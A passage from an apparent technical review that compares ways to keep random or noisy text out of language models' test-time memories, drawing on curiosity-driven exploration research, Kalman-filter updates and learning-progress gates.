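Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave their world model two outputs. The first is the usual prediction of the next observation. The second is a variance, σ̂², which estimates how large the squared error will be. If e is the actual error, training minimises

e²/(2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

A high predicted variance makes an error cheaper in the first term but adds a cost in the second, so the model can't lower its loss by treating everything as noise. With λ = 1, the best variance to predict is exactly the average squared error. The curiosity reward is

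r = e² − ησ̂²

averaged over the pixels, where η sets how much of the expected noise to subtract. For a fair coin, σ̂² settles at 0.25. The squared error is also 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero.

The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, but subtracting the predicted variance made the two rewards equal. The second test used grid mazes in which one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. This noise made an ordinary curious agent visit far fewer places but hardly affected the variance-predicting agent.

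The method also beat RND and the action-based features in versions of Super Mario and Space Invaders with a button that showed random pictures. Without the button, those two older methods did better.

### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five world models and rewarded the agent for the variance among their predictions:

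r = average over i of ‖f_i(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here f_i is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average prediction. The models start from different random weights and train on different samples of the agent's experience, so their predictions differ for a room that the agent has rarely visited. When the agent watches a noisy television, the models all learn to predict the same average picture. Their predictions are still wrong every time, but they match, so the reward disappears.

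In the same digit test, disagreement fell almost to zero for both kinds of pairs. In the maze, disagreement worked about as well as prediction error when there was no television, and better when there was a television with a remote control.

Hou and colleagues later compared these methods in a task where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. They measured coverage, the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agent visited.

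| What the bonus measures | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Prediction error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |

Disagreement held up best of the three, though it still lost a third of its coverage. The variance method did badly even without noise, possibly because the variance output doesn't distinguish random errors from errors the model hasn't yet learned to avoid, so the agent may stop seeking out either. In the digit test, Hou and colleagues found that the variance method took about 400 training steps for its rewards to reach zero, and until then it gave different rewards for the random and predictable pairs.

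### Changes in belief

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, rewarded the agent for how much an observation changes the model's beliefs. Their model keeps a probability distribution over its weights w instead of one fixed set, and the reward is

r = η · KL( p(w | history and new observation) ‖ p(w | history) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

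Suppose a learner is estimating a single average, its belief has variance P, and each observation has noise of variance R. The expected change in belief from one observation is ½ log₂(1 + P/R) bits. If P and R both start at 1, the expected change from the first observation is 0.5 bits. After 20 observations, P has shrunk to 1/21 and the expected change from the next one is only 0.03 bits, but the expected squared prediction error, P + R, has fallen only by about half, from 2 to 1.05.

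Houthooft and colleagues approximate the change in belief by multiplying each weight's squared gradient by that weight's remaining variance. Titans also uses the gradient, but without a variance term, so its surprise can stay high however often the memory has processed the same kind of noise.

Of the three rewards, belief change has the clearest theoretical case but the least evidence on noisy TVs. Houthooft and colleagues tested it on control tasks with rare rewards, such as swinging up a pole, but not on a noisy TV. Hou and colleagues say that such methods need a lot of compute and are hard to scale to images.

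### An ensemble of memories

Disagreement doesn't transfer neatly to a test-time memory. Suppose five matrix memories start with different contents, then receive the same tokens with the same step size θ. Each write moves all five towards the same value, which multiplies their differences for that key by 1 − θ, whatever the value is. Their disagreement therefore reflects how often the key has occurred and doesn't measure how noisy its values are.

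The memories would have to receive different tokens. If each one skips half of the tokens at random and θ is 0.1, the variance among them on a noisy key levels off at about 0.027σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The squared prediction error on the same key is 1.05σ², so using disagreement instead of prediction error reduces the noise signal about 39-fold. Some noise remains because a constant step size keeps each memory moving towards whatever it received last. Skipping tokens also makes each memory miss half of the facts that appear only once.

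The extra computation and storage depend on what the model has to copy. For example, if a model's token vectors have 2,048 numbers and each memory's keys and values have 128, one memory holds 16,384 numbers and five hold 81,920. For each token, the model needs about a million multiplications to make the key, value and query and to convert the answer back into a token vector. Reading and writing one memory adds only about 50,000. Using five memories instead of one therefore increases the arithmetic by roughly a fifth, but the chip has to store and move five times as much memory content, which can slow text generation considerably.

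*InDRiVE* (2025), a system for learning to drive, reduces the compute an ensemble needs by attaching several small predictors to one shared world model. A matrix memory would gain less from this, because the matrix itself must be copied. Pathak and colleagues also tried a single network that imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off some of its units, but it did worse than five separate models.

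### The Kalman gain

The variance method is easier to adapt. Instead of subtracting expected noise from the error, a memory can take a smaller step when it expects more noise. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, provides the formula:

K = P/(P + R)

P is the uncertainty in the stored value, expressed as a variance, and R is the variance of the noise in the new value. K replaces the step size θ. After the write, P falls to (1 − K)P.

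| | R = 1 | R = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Step size for the first value, with P = 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| P after the first write | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Step size for the second value | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The shrinking step protects old content. With a fixed step of 0.1, a fact keeps 12% of its strength after 20 noisy tokens are written to its key. With a Kalman step that starts at 0.1 (P = 1 and R = 9), it keeps 31%.

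A Kalman filter also adds some uncertainty back to P between observations to allow for drift (changes in the facts themselves), which keeps the memory able to learn. If it adds 0.1 per token in the R = 9 case, P drops from 1 to 0.9 with each write and then returns to 1. The update is then the plain delta rule with a fixed step size of 0.1.

*Kalman Delta Networks* (Bui, Huang and Ying, 2026) describes DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention as having the form of a Kalman filter that doesn't track the error covariance P. These models calculate the step size from the current token alone, so a stored fact gets no extra protection for having appeared many times.

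### Kalman-style layers in language models

Several groups have put the missing uncertainty back. They differ in where the noise estimate R comes from.

Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Gated KalmaNet*, fit the memory to all earlier key-value pairs together by minimising

λ‖M‖² + Σ η_i ‖Mk_i − v_i‖²

The quantity 1/η_i takes the place of R, so a low weight η_i would mark a token as noisy. But in the experiments, every token entered with a weight of 1 that faded over time, so the memory never treated one new token as noisier than another. Peng and colleagues now recommend a later variant, which adds a learned weight for each token, because it improves results on long texts. They have released models with 8 and 32 billion parameters that combine this kind of memory with other layers.

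Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, have the model estimate the reliability of each token. As confidence builds, new tokens change the memory less. Training fixes a single drift rate for all texts.

Bui and colleagues use the current token to calculate both the noise and the drift. An exact filter would need a second matrix to record how the uncertainties of different key directions relate, which would double the state when keys and values have equal length. Bui and colleagues instead keep either one uncertainty for each number in the key or one for the whole memory. With 128-number keys, either choice adds less than 1% to the state, compared with 400% for an ensemble of five.

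The version that stores one uncertainty for each number in the key does not record which combinations of those numbers it has already observed, so it can overestimate its uncertainty and write too strongly when a similar key returns. Bui and colleagues compensate by making each observation reduce the uncertainty more.

At 1.3 billion parameters, this version did better than Kimi Delta Attention on needle tests. At 4,000 tokens, it found 74.6% of numbers hidden in essays, compared with 62.2%, and 48.6% of long random identifiers, compared with 43.2%. At 8,000 tokens, twice the training length, most of the advantage on essays was gone, with scores of 25.8% and 23.6%. The identifier result is also encouraging because a memory that treated all random strings as noise should have found fewer of them.

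*FILT3R* (2026) adds a Kalman-style step to the fast-weight memory of an existing 3D scene reconstruction model, without retraining the model. This improved results, more so on longer sequences. But with the default settings, the step size in the simpler version of the method stayed at its lower limit and was therefore constant. That version's improvement came from writing less overall, not from recognising noise.

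### A test with false values

*Voltic* (Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray, 2026) has the most direct test of how these layers handle noise. Its memory, also called Voltic, learns separate estimates of how fast facts change and how unreliable each observation is. It should write with a larger step size when facts change quickly, because old content is then less useful, and with a smaller one when observations are unreliable.

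Small two-layer models read a list of keys and values three times and then had to give the current value for each key. In one condition, each displayed value had a 25% chance of being false. In another, each key's true value had a 30% chance of changing before the second reading and again before the third. A final condition combined both. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Model | No changes or errors | False values | Changing values | Both |
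|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltic-D | 100.0% | 88.3% | 99.3% | 69.9% |
| Voltic-Q | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 72.9% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 100.0% | 84.1% | 48.8% | 70.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 99.9% | 71.4% | 70.3% | 65.1% |
| Kalman Linear Attention | 84.9% | 69.4% | 75.3% | 47.6% |

In the second column of scores, a model that always repeated the last value would be right 75% of the time, and one that took the majority, guessing when all three values differed, would be right about 89% of the time. Voltic's score is therefore close to the best possible. Kimi Delta Attention isn't far behind, even though it doesn't track uncertainty, and the gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of its score. Kalman Linear Attention does track uncertainty and still scored below 75%, but it also scored poorly on clean lists.

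The combined condition can't show whether any model distinguished change from noise, because repeating the last value is about the best strategy. Suppose the first two values agree and the third differs. A real change that the list displays correctly has a probability of 0.3 × 0.75 = 22.5%, and a false third value with no change has a probability of 0.7 × 0.25 = 17.5%, so the last value is still the better guess. Repeating it gives a score of 75%, which no model reached.

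Hejabi and colleagues deliberately calculate both estimates from the input alone, not from the memory's errors. This keeps the calculation fast, but ten contradictory values in a row don't raise the noise estimate unless the slow weights classify the input as unreliable. Each write also increases the memory's confidence, however much the values vary. With P and R both starting at 1 and no drift, 20 writes reduce the step size for the next value to 4.5%. Someone who repeated a falsehood early in a text could therefore make the memory resistant to a later correction.

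### Surprisal minus entropy

A language model already has an estimate of its own uncertainty. Before each token arrives, it has assigned a probability to every possible token, and the entropy of those probabilities is the surprisal it should expect on average. The model can subtract one from the other:

excess surprise = −log₂ p(token) − H

where H is the entropy in bits. This is the language-model counterpart of subtracting a predicted variance.

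When a model correctly predicts that a digit is random, it gives each possibility a probability of 1/10. Every digit then has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, which equals the entropy, so the excess is zero. If the model instead gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. If the unlikely word appears, its surprisal is 6.64 bits and the excess is 6.56 bits.

When noise has uneven probabilities, the excess averages zero but can be positive or negative for individual tokens. A memory can't make a negative write, so it would have to treat negative values as zero, which raises the average. For four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the new average is 0.375 bits per token. The raw surprisal averages 1.75 bits, so the rule still removes most of the surprise due to noise.

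The calculation takes very little compute, but its result can come too late to use. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, one layer at a time, so the memory in an early layer writes before the final layer has calculated any probabilities. The rule fits more easily into designs that update after reading a batch of text, such as the model of Tandon and colleagues, or into filters that select whole passages by perplexity.

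### How well the methods transfer

All of these methods can reduce the damage from genuinely random text, such as the identifiers in a log file, if the noise estimate is good. A curious agent's estimate improves as it keeps watching the noisy television. A text-reading memory may process only a few tokens before noise damages it, so its slow weights must already have learned to recognize noise. Training on text that includes logs, encoded files and corrupted pages should help.

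Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that noise estimates may be unreliable on data unlike the training data, which is where an agent most needs them. Entropy has the same problem. If digits are random but the model wrongly gives one of them a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally, surprise exceeds the entropy of the model's prediction by an average of 1.27 bits per digit instead of zero. The memory would keep writing noise until the model corrected its probabilities. As with the other learned gates, an attacker could search for inputs that fool the noise estimate.

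Surprisal minus entropy gives every character of a random password an excess of zero, so the memory would discard it, along with phone numbers and booking references. Disagreement is high for any unfamiliar key, so an ensemble would store the password on its first appearance, but it would also store a corrupted file whose keys are all new. A Kalman-style memory could in principle do better, because it can be trained to give a low R to random strings that people tend to ask about later. The identifier scores of Bui and colleagues suggest that this is possible. The Kalman step also needs little computation, which adds to the case for it as the most promising of these remedies for a language model's memory.

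None of these methods can detect false information. If a web page gives a false date for a meeting, the page looks like ordinary prose, with nothing to indicate noise. Excess surprise is high because the model was confident of the true date, so the rule gives the false one high priority for storage. A Kalman-style memory resists a single contradiction of a well-supported fact. Starting from P = 1, with R = 1 and no drift, nine appearances of a date reduce P to 0.1, and one false date then moves the memory by only 9%. But the filter gives every repetition equal weight, so ten copies of the false date would outweigh the nine true ones.

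## Gating on learning progress

A learner can also check whether its predictions improve, without estimating noise. Its errors shrink as it revisits an unfamiliar room but not as it keeps watching static, so rewarding the drop in error, known as learning progress, favours the room.

Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, the same year he described the flaw in rewarding raw error. Bhaskara and Wang write the simplest version as

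r = e(w_t) − e(w_{t+1})

Here e is the world model's error on the current transition, and w_t and w_{t+1} are the model's weights before and after one training step on that transition. Oudeyer and colleagues built an agent on a similar principle in 2007. *Subjective functions* (2025) credits them with the insight that improvement is a better reward than the current level of performance, but adds that errors in raw observations can be very noisy, which makes it hard to measure how much they fall. Two recent methods deal with this by learning what error to expect.

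### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues use two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log MSE

MSE is the current dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation. g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of log MSE for the previous version of the dynamics model, given the observation o and action a. If an update halves the error in some room, the reward is log 2, about 0.69, whether the error fell from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.002 to 0.001. On static, both versions have the same average error, so the reward averages zero.

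The agent calculates this reward before the dynamics model trains on the new observation, so the reward measures progress on data the model has not yet trained on. This is very important for memories.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero only when the model has learned nothing, and is otherwise at least proportional to the change in belief that VIME rewards. The proof depends on the error model's averaging, because if a single old error is used instead, the reward can be negative even when the model has learned something.

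In the test with pairs of handwritten digits, the rewards for random and predictable pairs both fell to zero after about 150 training steps, much sooner than with the method that subtracts a predicted variance. The next test used a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. One version had no noise, one had a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and one had an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the noisy action, more than any other method. Without noise, it visited about 1,269, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited by a method that rewards unfamiliar places.

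In the valley-climbing car task, the method's coverage fell from 76.5% to 67.0% when the agent could trigger noise. Using disagreement among models instead gave higher coverage without noise but somewhat lower coverage with it, at 61.0%. The evidence for the difference under noise is weak, because coverage there varied widely between the five runs.

The experiments also covered three Atari games, each with and without idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of the six comparisons, and the noise never lowered its score by more than 4.7%. The strongest method on the clean version of Space Invaders lost its entire score under noise.

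### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader goal. Each training step should reduce the model's error on everything the agent has visited so far, not just on the current transition. Calculating this directly would mean running the model over the whole history at every step. But if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, most of the terms cancel. For each transition, the successive improvements add up to the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training:

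r = e(w_t) − e(w_final)

For a random transition, the final error is the noise floor. This error can't be measured in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain just after each training step. The critic only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict, which is easier than predicting the transition.

The test used a grid of 30 × 30 cells, each with a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell showed the same picture on every visit. In the right half, each visit showed a new random picture, for which even the best possible prediction has an error of about 7.07. The agent started on the random side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable left half, averaged over five runs, and the share of late steps that the agent spent there.

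| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error | Late steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | About 0% |
| RND bonus based on the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND bonus based on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus a floor estimated separately for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
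| Error minus the critic's estimate of the floor | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the true floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Using the critic's estimate gave nearly the same result as using the true floor. Its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the correct value by step 400, long before the world model finished learning.

The two RND results differ because a cell's position stays the same from visit to visit, while a random picture is new every time.

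Time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the errors. With the bonus for rarely visited cells, the agent spent most of its late steps there and still had a large error, while with separate estimates for each cell it spent only 32.0% of them there and did well. The grid is also very simple, and because it has no walls, random moves are an unusually strong baseline.

Schmidhuber's one-step reward did worse than random moves, which is the most important result for memories. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor performance to the variability of single measurements. Bias is another problem, because a model that has just trained on a random picture will usually predict that picture better, even though it has learned nothing about the next one.

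### Progress on the same token is surprise again

A delta-rule memory has the same bias in an exact form. Let e be its error on a token whose key has length 1. After a write with step size θ, the error on that token is (1 − θ)e, so the loss falls by

½‖e‖² − ½(1 − θ)²‖e‖² = θ(2 − θ)‖e‖²/2

The fall is proportional to the squared error, whatever the token contains. With θ = 0.1, the loss falls by 19% for a useful fact and by 19% for a random character. Ranking tokens by this kind of progress gives exactly the same order as ranking them by surprise. (If θ differs between tokens, the order can change, but only because of the learned gate.)

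The problem also arises outside matrix memories. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used learning progress to choose which task a network should practise next. They show that, for small steps, the expected fall in loss on the training sample is the true progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradient. So if two tasks offer equal true progress, the one with the noisier gradient scores higher.

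They also tried an estimate of progress that needs less compute, the squared length of the gradient, which in Titans would be the square of the momentary surprise. In a task that required copying random sequences, choosing exercises this way worked much worse than choosing them evenly. The direct same-sample measure did better and was the most consistent signal in the networks they trained in the ordinary way. But they averaged over batches of 16 or 32 sequences, which reduces the effect of noise, and a memory that writes after every token doesn't average this way.

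*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) distinguishes learning progress from the "amount of learning", which includes how far a learner's weights move. Surprise-gating is based on the amount of learning, and noise can move weights a long way.

Testing the write on a fresh value removes the bias. Suppose the values under a key have average μ and variance σ², and the memory currently returns m. After one write, the expected fall in loss on another value under the same key is

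½[θ(2 − θ)‖μ − m‖² − θ²σ²]

The first term is the gain from moving the memory towards the average, and the second is the noise stored in the process. The table compares two equally surprising inputs, with θ = 0.1.

| Input | Expected squared error | Expected fall on the same token | Expected fall on a fresh value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example of a pair that never varies | 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
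| Noise around an average already in memory | 1 | 0.095 | −0.005 |

The memory needs to test its writes on a substantial amount of later text, because a single fresh value isn't enough for a reliable test. If the noise is normally distributed, 48% of the noisy writes in the second row would appear to help on one fresh value by chance. Averaging over 100 values and requiring at least half the gain in the first row would let through fewer than one in a thousand of these writes.

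### The trial write

A memory could do this in three steps:

1. The model reads a chunk of text and calculates the write, but sets it aside.
2. It reads the next chunk with the old memory, then calculates the loss on that chunk both with and without the write.
3. It keeps the write if the loss is lower with it, and otherwise discards it.

Many designs already process text in a way that suits this procedure. In Ouyang and colleagues' method, for example, each chunk can read only the writes from earlier chunks. The last token of a chunk produces no write, because its target would come from the next chunk, so a chunk's writes don't use any text from the chunk that follows.

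The amount of extra computation depends on which layers contain the memory. In Tandon and colleagues' design, only the last quarter of the layers changes during reading, so the second loss calculation can reuse the earlier layers' results and adds roughly a quarter of a forward pass. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has delta-rule memories throughout its 48 layers, so it would need almost a full second pass. Each memory could instead compare its own associative loss, which takes far less computation, but Liu and colleagues found that matching keys to values more closely can coincide with worse performance on real tasks.

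The write is also delayed by one chunk, which is about 1,000 tokens in the design of Tandon and colleagues. Attention over recent text can cover that gap. While a write is pending, the model must store either the proposed change or a second copy of the fast weights, which doubles the size of the memory.

### Systems that test their updates

At least two systems from 2026 use this procedure, though neither applies it to Titans or a delta-rule memory. The closer one comes from *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026), which examines what happens when a model of the kind Tandon and colleagues designed keeps training on its own output.

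Their models read about 8,000 tokens of a book, then generated roughly 108,000 tokens, training on each chunk as they went. The researchers periodically measured the loss on later passages from the same book. By the end, the smallest model's loss was 3.01 nats higher than that of a model that discarded those updates (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The gap was 6.00 nats for a medium-sized model and 0.40 for the largest. Sampling from the full predicted probabilities, which in theory makes the average update zero, still left the smallest model 1.45 nats worse.

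One experiment directly measured the gap between progress on the same text and progress on fresh text. Two identical copies of a model processed the same chunk of generated text, and only one kept the update. Keeping the update lowered the loss on that chunk by 0.035 nats on average, but raised the loss on the next passage of real text by 0.038.

Settlement, the proposed remedy, holds each update until it can test the update on an independent passage of real text, and keeps it if the loss on that passage doesn't rise. With Settlement, the small model kept only 22 of 936 updates from generated text. Its final loss was 0.07 nats higher than that of a model that discarded all of these updates, compared with 3.18 nats higher for a model that kept them all.

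On a stream of real text, settlement kept 89 of 113 updates and improved the loss by 0.053 nats relative to making no updates, compared with 0.045 nats from keeping all of them.

Updates that pass separately can still do harm when combined. In another experiment, the researchers tested each pending update against the same starting weights, then added together all that passed. Every update passed, but the combined result was 1.09 nats worse than making no updates. This resembles the overshoot that occurs when a memory adds up many gradients computed from the weights at the start of a chunk. Settlement avoids it by testing each update on top of those it has already accepted, so it can't test pending updates in parallel.

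These results support testing on fresh text, but they concern a different kind of bad input from static. Without the test, the small model's output became almost entirely repetitive, so the harmful text was highly predictable. Luo and colleagues used random tokens in one experiment, but the model only read them and didn't train on them. They also didn't test Settlement against an attacker.

The other system controls a robot. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *VANE*, adapt a small set of learned vectors that guide the robot's actions. The system calculates an update on a separate copy while the old vectors stay in control, then compares how well the two versions predict later camera images. It accepts the update only if three conditions hold:

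- Predictions improve for the parts of the image that the update focused on.
- Predictions for the whole image don't get worse.
- The new version does better in most of the individual comparisons.

On one simulated robot, the complete system raised the average success rate by 3.2 percentage points over ordinary test-time training. Ji and colleagues report that gains on a second robot depended on the task.

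Designers can still easily miss the option of testing on later input. *When to Ponder* (2026) also decides whether a language model should update its fast weights or skip a chunk, but it is another surprise gate because it bases the decision on the reconstruction loss for the current chunk.

### What a progress gate would keep

A trial write works well for patterns that continue across chunks, such as the layout of a report, an author's vocabulary or the naming conventions in a large program. Storing them makes the next chunk easier to predict, which the test can measure. The test would also reject many writes from a corrupted file, because one stretch of random characters doesn't help predict the next.

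The test works badly for facts that appear once. Suppose a user gives a password and then discusses something else for an hour. The next chunk doesn't use the password, so storing it produces no measurable benefit. If its key is perpendicular to all the keys in that chunk, the loss is identical with and without the write. A rule that accepts ties, as Settlement's does, would store the password, but also any random text whose keys don't recur. A rule that requires an improvement would discard both. Because the model tests a whole chunk's write at once, whether it stores the password may depend mostly on the surrounding text.

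Waiting longer would help only if the model waited until someone asked for the password. In Kim and Kothari's DeltaNet training data, half of the questions came more than about 10,000 tokens after the relevant fact, and some came after 20,000. With 1,000-token chunks, the model would have to keep ten to twenty writes pending at a time, and it would still have no signal for when to stop waiting.

The gate can also accept worthless text that is easy to learn. A web page might contain a long table in an invented format, where each part makes the next more predictable. The memory would keep learning the format even if nobody needed it. A single pattern stops producing progress once the memory has learned it, but the page's author can add another.

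A false meeting date would also pass the gate if the page repeated it in the next chunk, because storing the date makes the repetition easier to predict. A genuine correction that appeared only once would not have this advantage. Testing on text from a trusted source would prevent a page's own repetition from helping its claims pass, but a trusted book contains no information about the meeting date.

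The procedure therefore fits lasting weights better than the memory for a single text. Learning progress is the wrong criterion for a memory that has to retain a booking reference from a single mention. A company that trains shared weights on many conversations can wait, can test each update on trusted text from other sources, and has little reason to store one user's password. The same test could help decide what moves from fast memory into lasting weights in the "sleep" design of Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues.

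## Changing what is predicted, and gating on usefulness

Subtracting noise and measuring progress both leave the prediction task unchanged and correct the error afterwards. Some curiosity researchers instead changed the task so that noise would cause little error.

### Four targets that leave out noise

Features trained to reveal the agent's own action leave out noise that the agent doesn't cause, but keep noise that it triggers. They may also leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that matter to the agent but that it can't control, such as another driver's car. But that car's position hardly helps the network infer the agent's action, so training does little to make the network encode it. Dropping detail still helped in their mazes, even without added noise. When the agent started furthest from the goal, the action-based features led to a perfect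 score in 66% of runs, while agents that predicted pixels never succeeded.

In random network distillation, a second network, f̂, learns to reproduce what a fixed random network, f, computes from the current observation x. The bonus is

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target is deterministic, and the designer can make f̂ large enough to represent f, so the remaining error is mostly on observations unlike those in the training data. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits and found that the error on new examples of a digit fell as f̂ trained on more examples of it. With the bonus alone, their agent consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

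The weak point, as in the four-room maze, is noise that takes many forms. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) warn that the second network may never learn such noise well. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports a separate flaw in the bonuses, which are uneven across states at the start of training and inconsistent again after many updates.

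*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) replaces prediction error with distance. The agent stores observations from the current episode, and a network estimates whether each new observation is within k steps of a stored one. As *A Short Survey On Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, the agent earns a bonus and stores the observation only if it is far enough from those in memory. One press of the remote leads from any television channel to any other, so flipping channels should soon earn nothing. That depends on the network recognising the channels, which would be harder with a new random picture each time than with eight fixed ones. A distance bonus can also reward pointless trips. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) gives the example of an agent that earns a bonus for walking to the far wall of an empty dead end, even though it could have predicted everything there.

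Jarrett and colleagues let the model explain the outcome after the fact. In their example, someone bets that a hidden die will show a 6 and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but anyone who knows the game can work out afterwards that the die showed 1 to 5, and given that fact the loss is certain. Their agent therefore learns a latent variable z, a hidden quantity inferred from the outcome, and uses it to reconstruct the next state s′. The reward is a weighted sum of two terms:

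- the reconstruction error, ‖s′ − f(s, a, z)‖²
- a penalty, log [p(z | s, a) / p(z)], which is zero on average only if z is independent of the state and action

For the eight-channel television, z can be the number of the randomly chosen channel. Once the model has learned what each channel shows, it can reconstruct the picture from z, and the reward disappears. Without the penalty, z could be a copy of s′, and the error would be zero everywhere, including in rooms the agent had never entered.

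The method is meant to handle noise whether or not it depends on the agent's state or actions. Jarrett and colleagues report the best results at the time on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, and no loss of performance without them.

| What the agent predicts or measures | Noise it removes | Noise it leaves | Closest counterpart in a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that reveal its own action | Noise that is simply present | Noise the agent triggers | Projections that drop irrelevant detail |
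| The output of a fixed random network | Chance in what happens next | Noise with so many forms that most look new | Values that frozen weights calculate from the current token |
| Steps from a stored observation | Noise within easy reach | Pictures the network can't place | Distance between a new key and stored keys |
| The next state, given a latent variable | Present and triggered noise | Randomness that the latent variable fails to capture | Keys that already contain the random part of the value |

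### What a memory can be surprised by

In Titans and the delta-rule models, the slow weights W_K and W_V determine what can cause an error. Suppose each token's vector is (1, r), where r is 1 or −1 at random, and all the tokens share a key. If the value includes both numbers, the squared error stays at about 1 however long the text runs. If W_V drops the second number, the value is always (1, 0), and with a step size of 0.1 the memory's error falls to 12% of its original size after 20 tokens. But the memory then can't store r, so if r is part of a password, the full password can't be recalled from it.

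Training shapes these projections to improve next-token prediction, much as Pathak and colleagues trained their features to identify actions. In both cases, the network can discard information that doesn't help with its task. No published work seems to measure how much noise a trained memory's projections discard.

The associative loss also resembles random network distillation, since the target is a fixed function of the current input, although here training has shaped that function. The resemblance is closest without Titans' convolution, which mixes in neighbouring tokens. The target is not random once the input is known, but the input itself can still be new, so a long random string still fills the memory with unfamiliar keys.

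Reachability has no good counterpart for a model reading text. The model moves forward one token at a time, so the number of steps between two passages measures only how far apart they are in the text. A memory could instead measure how far a new key is from the stored ones, but random strings would often be far from all of them.

The hindsight method has a closer counterpart. A key that fully determines the value leaves the memory with nothing to learn, much like a latent variable z that copies the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues avoid this with a penalty that keeps the predictable part of the outcome out of z. They want the agent to learn general truths and ignore "contingent facts about how the world happens to be". But those contingent facts are most of what is worth keeping in a memory. The date of a meeting can't be predicted from general knowledge about meetings, so a good latent variable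 would absorb it along with the letters of a password. A memory that wrote only the remaining error would learn the usual wording of meeting announcements but not the date of the meeting.

### The next position as the target

A designer can choose a target that is more useful to store, rather than remove unpredictable content. Ouyang and colleagues do this in TTT-NTP (test-time training with next-token prediction). They start with a released transformer and turn a weight matrix in some of its layers into fast weights. The target value is the hidden state at the next position (the vector that the same layer receives there) after a learned linear projection. Feng and colleagues' earlier design instead blends several neighbouring positions into the value.

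The table gives average scores on RULER's 13 tasks, at lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The models in the last three columns received the same amount of further training on long documents.

| Model | As released | Further training only | Feng and colleagues' design | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
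| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

On 215 questions about real long documents, TTT-NTP also raised accuracy from 25.6% to 31.2% for Llama (12 more correct answers) and from 26.5% to 30.2% for Mistral (8 more).

The comparison in the table changes both the target and how the model writes before answering, so it can't show which change helped. A separate experiment on Qwen3-4B changed only the target and found that this choice affects recall. At 16,000 tokens, the model scored 82.4 with the next hidden state as the target, compared with 68.9 to 73.3 for three blends of neighbouring positions. The gap was about five points at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

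It doesn't lower the noise floor, though, since random text makes the next state unpredictable too. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test noisy text.

The regression they use to write before an answer may help more against noise than the target does. Let λ be the strength of its penalty on large changes, and suppose n tokens share one key of length 1, and their values are pure noise with variance σ². The regression stores n/(n + λ) times the average value, so the noise in memory has a variance of

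nσ²/(n + λ)²

With n = 100 and λ = 1, this is about 0.01σ², compared with 0.053σ² for a delta-rule memory with a step size of 0.1. Adding up the 100 writes without correcting for the repeated key would leave 100σ². When Ouyang and colleagues removed this correction, Llama's average score fell to 12.6, compared with 55.8 for the released model, which they attribute to frequent keys dominating the write. But the averaging works only if the noisy tokens share keys.

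### Questions that arrive later

The outer loop can also train a memory directly on what someone will need from it. Kim and Kothari add a second term to the ordinary training loss:

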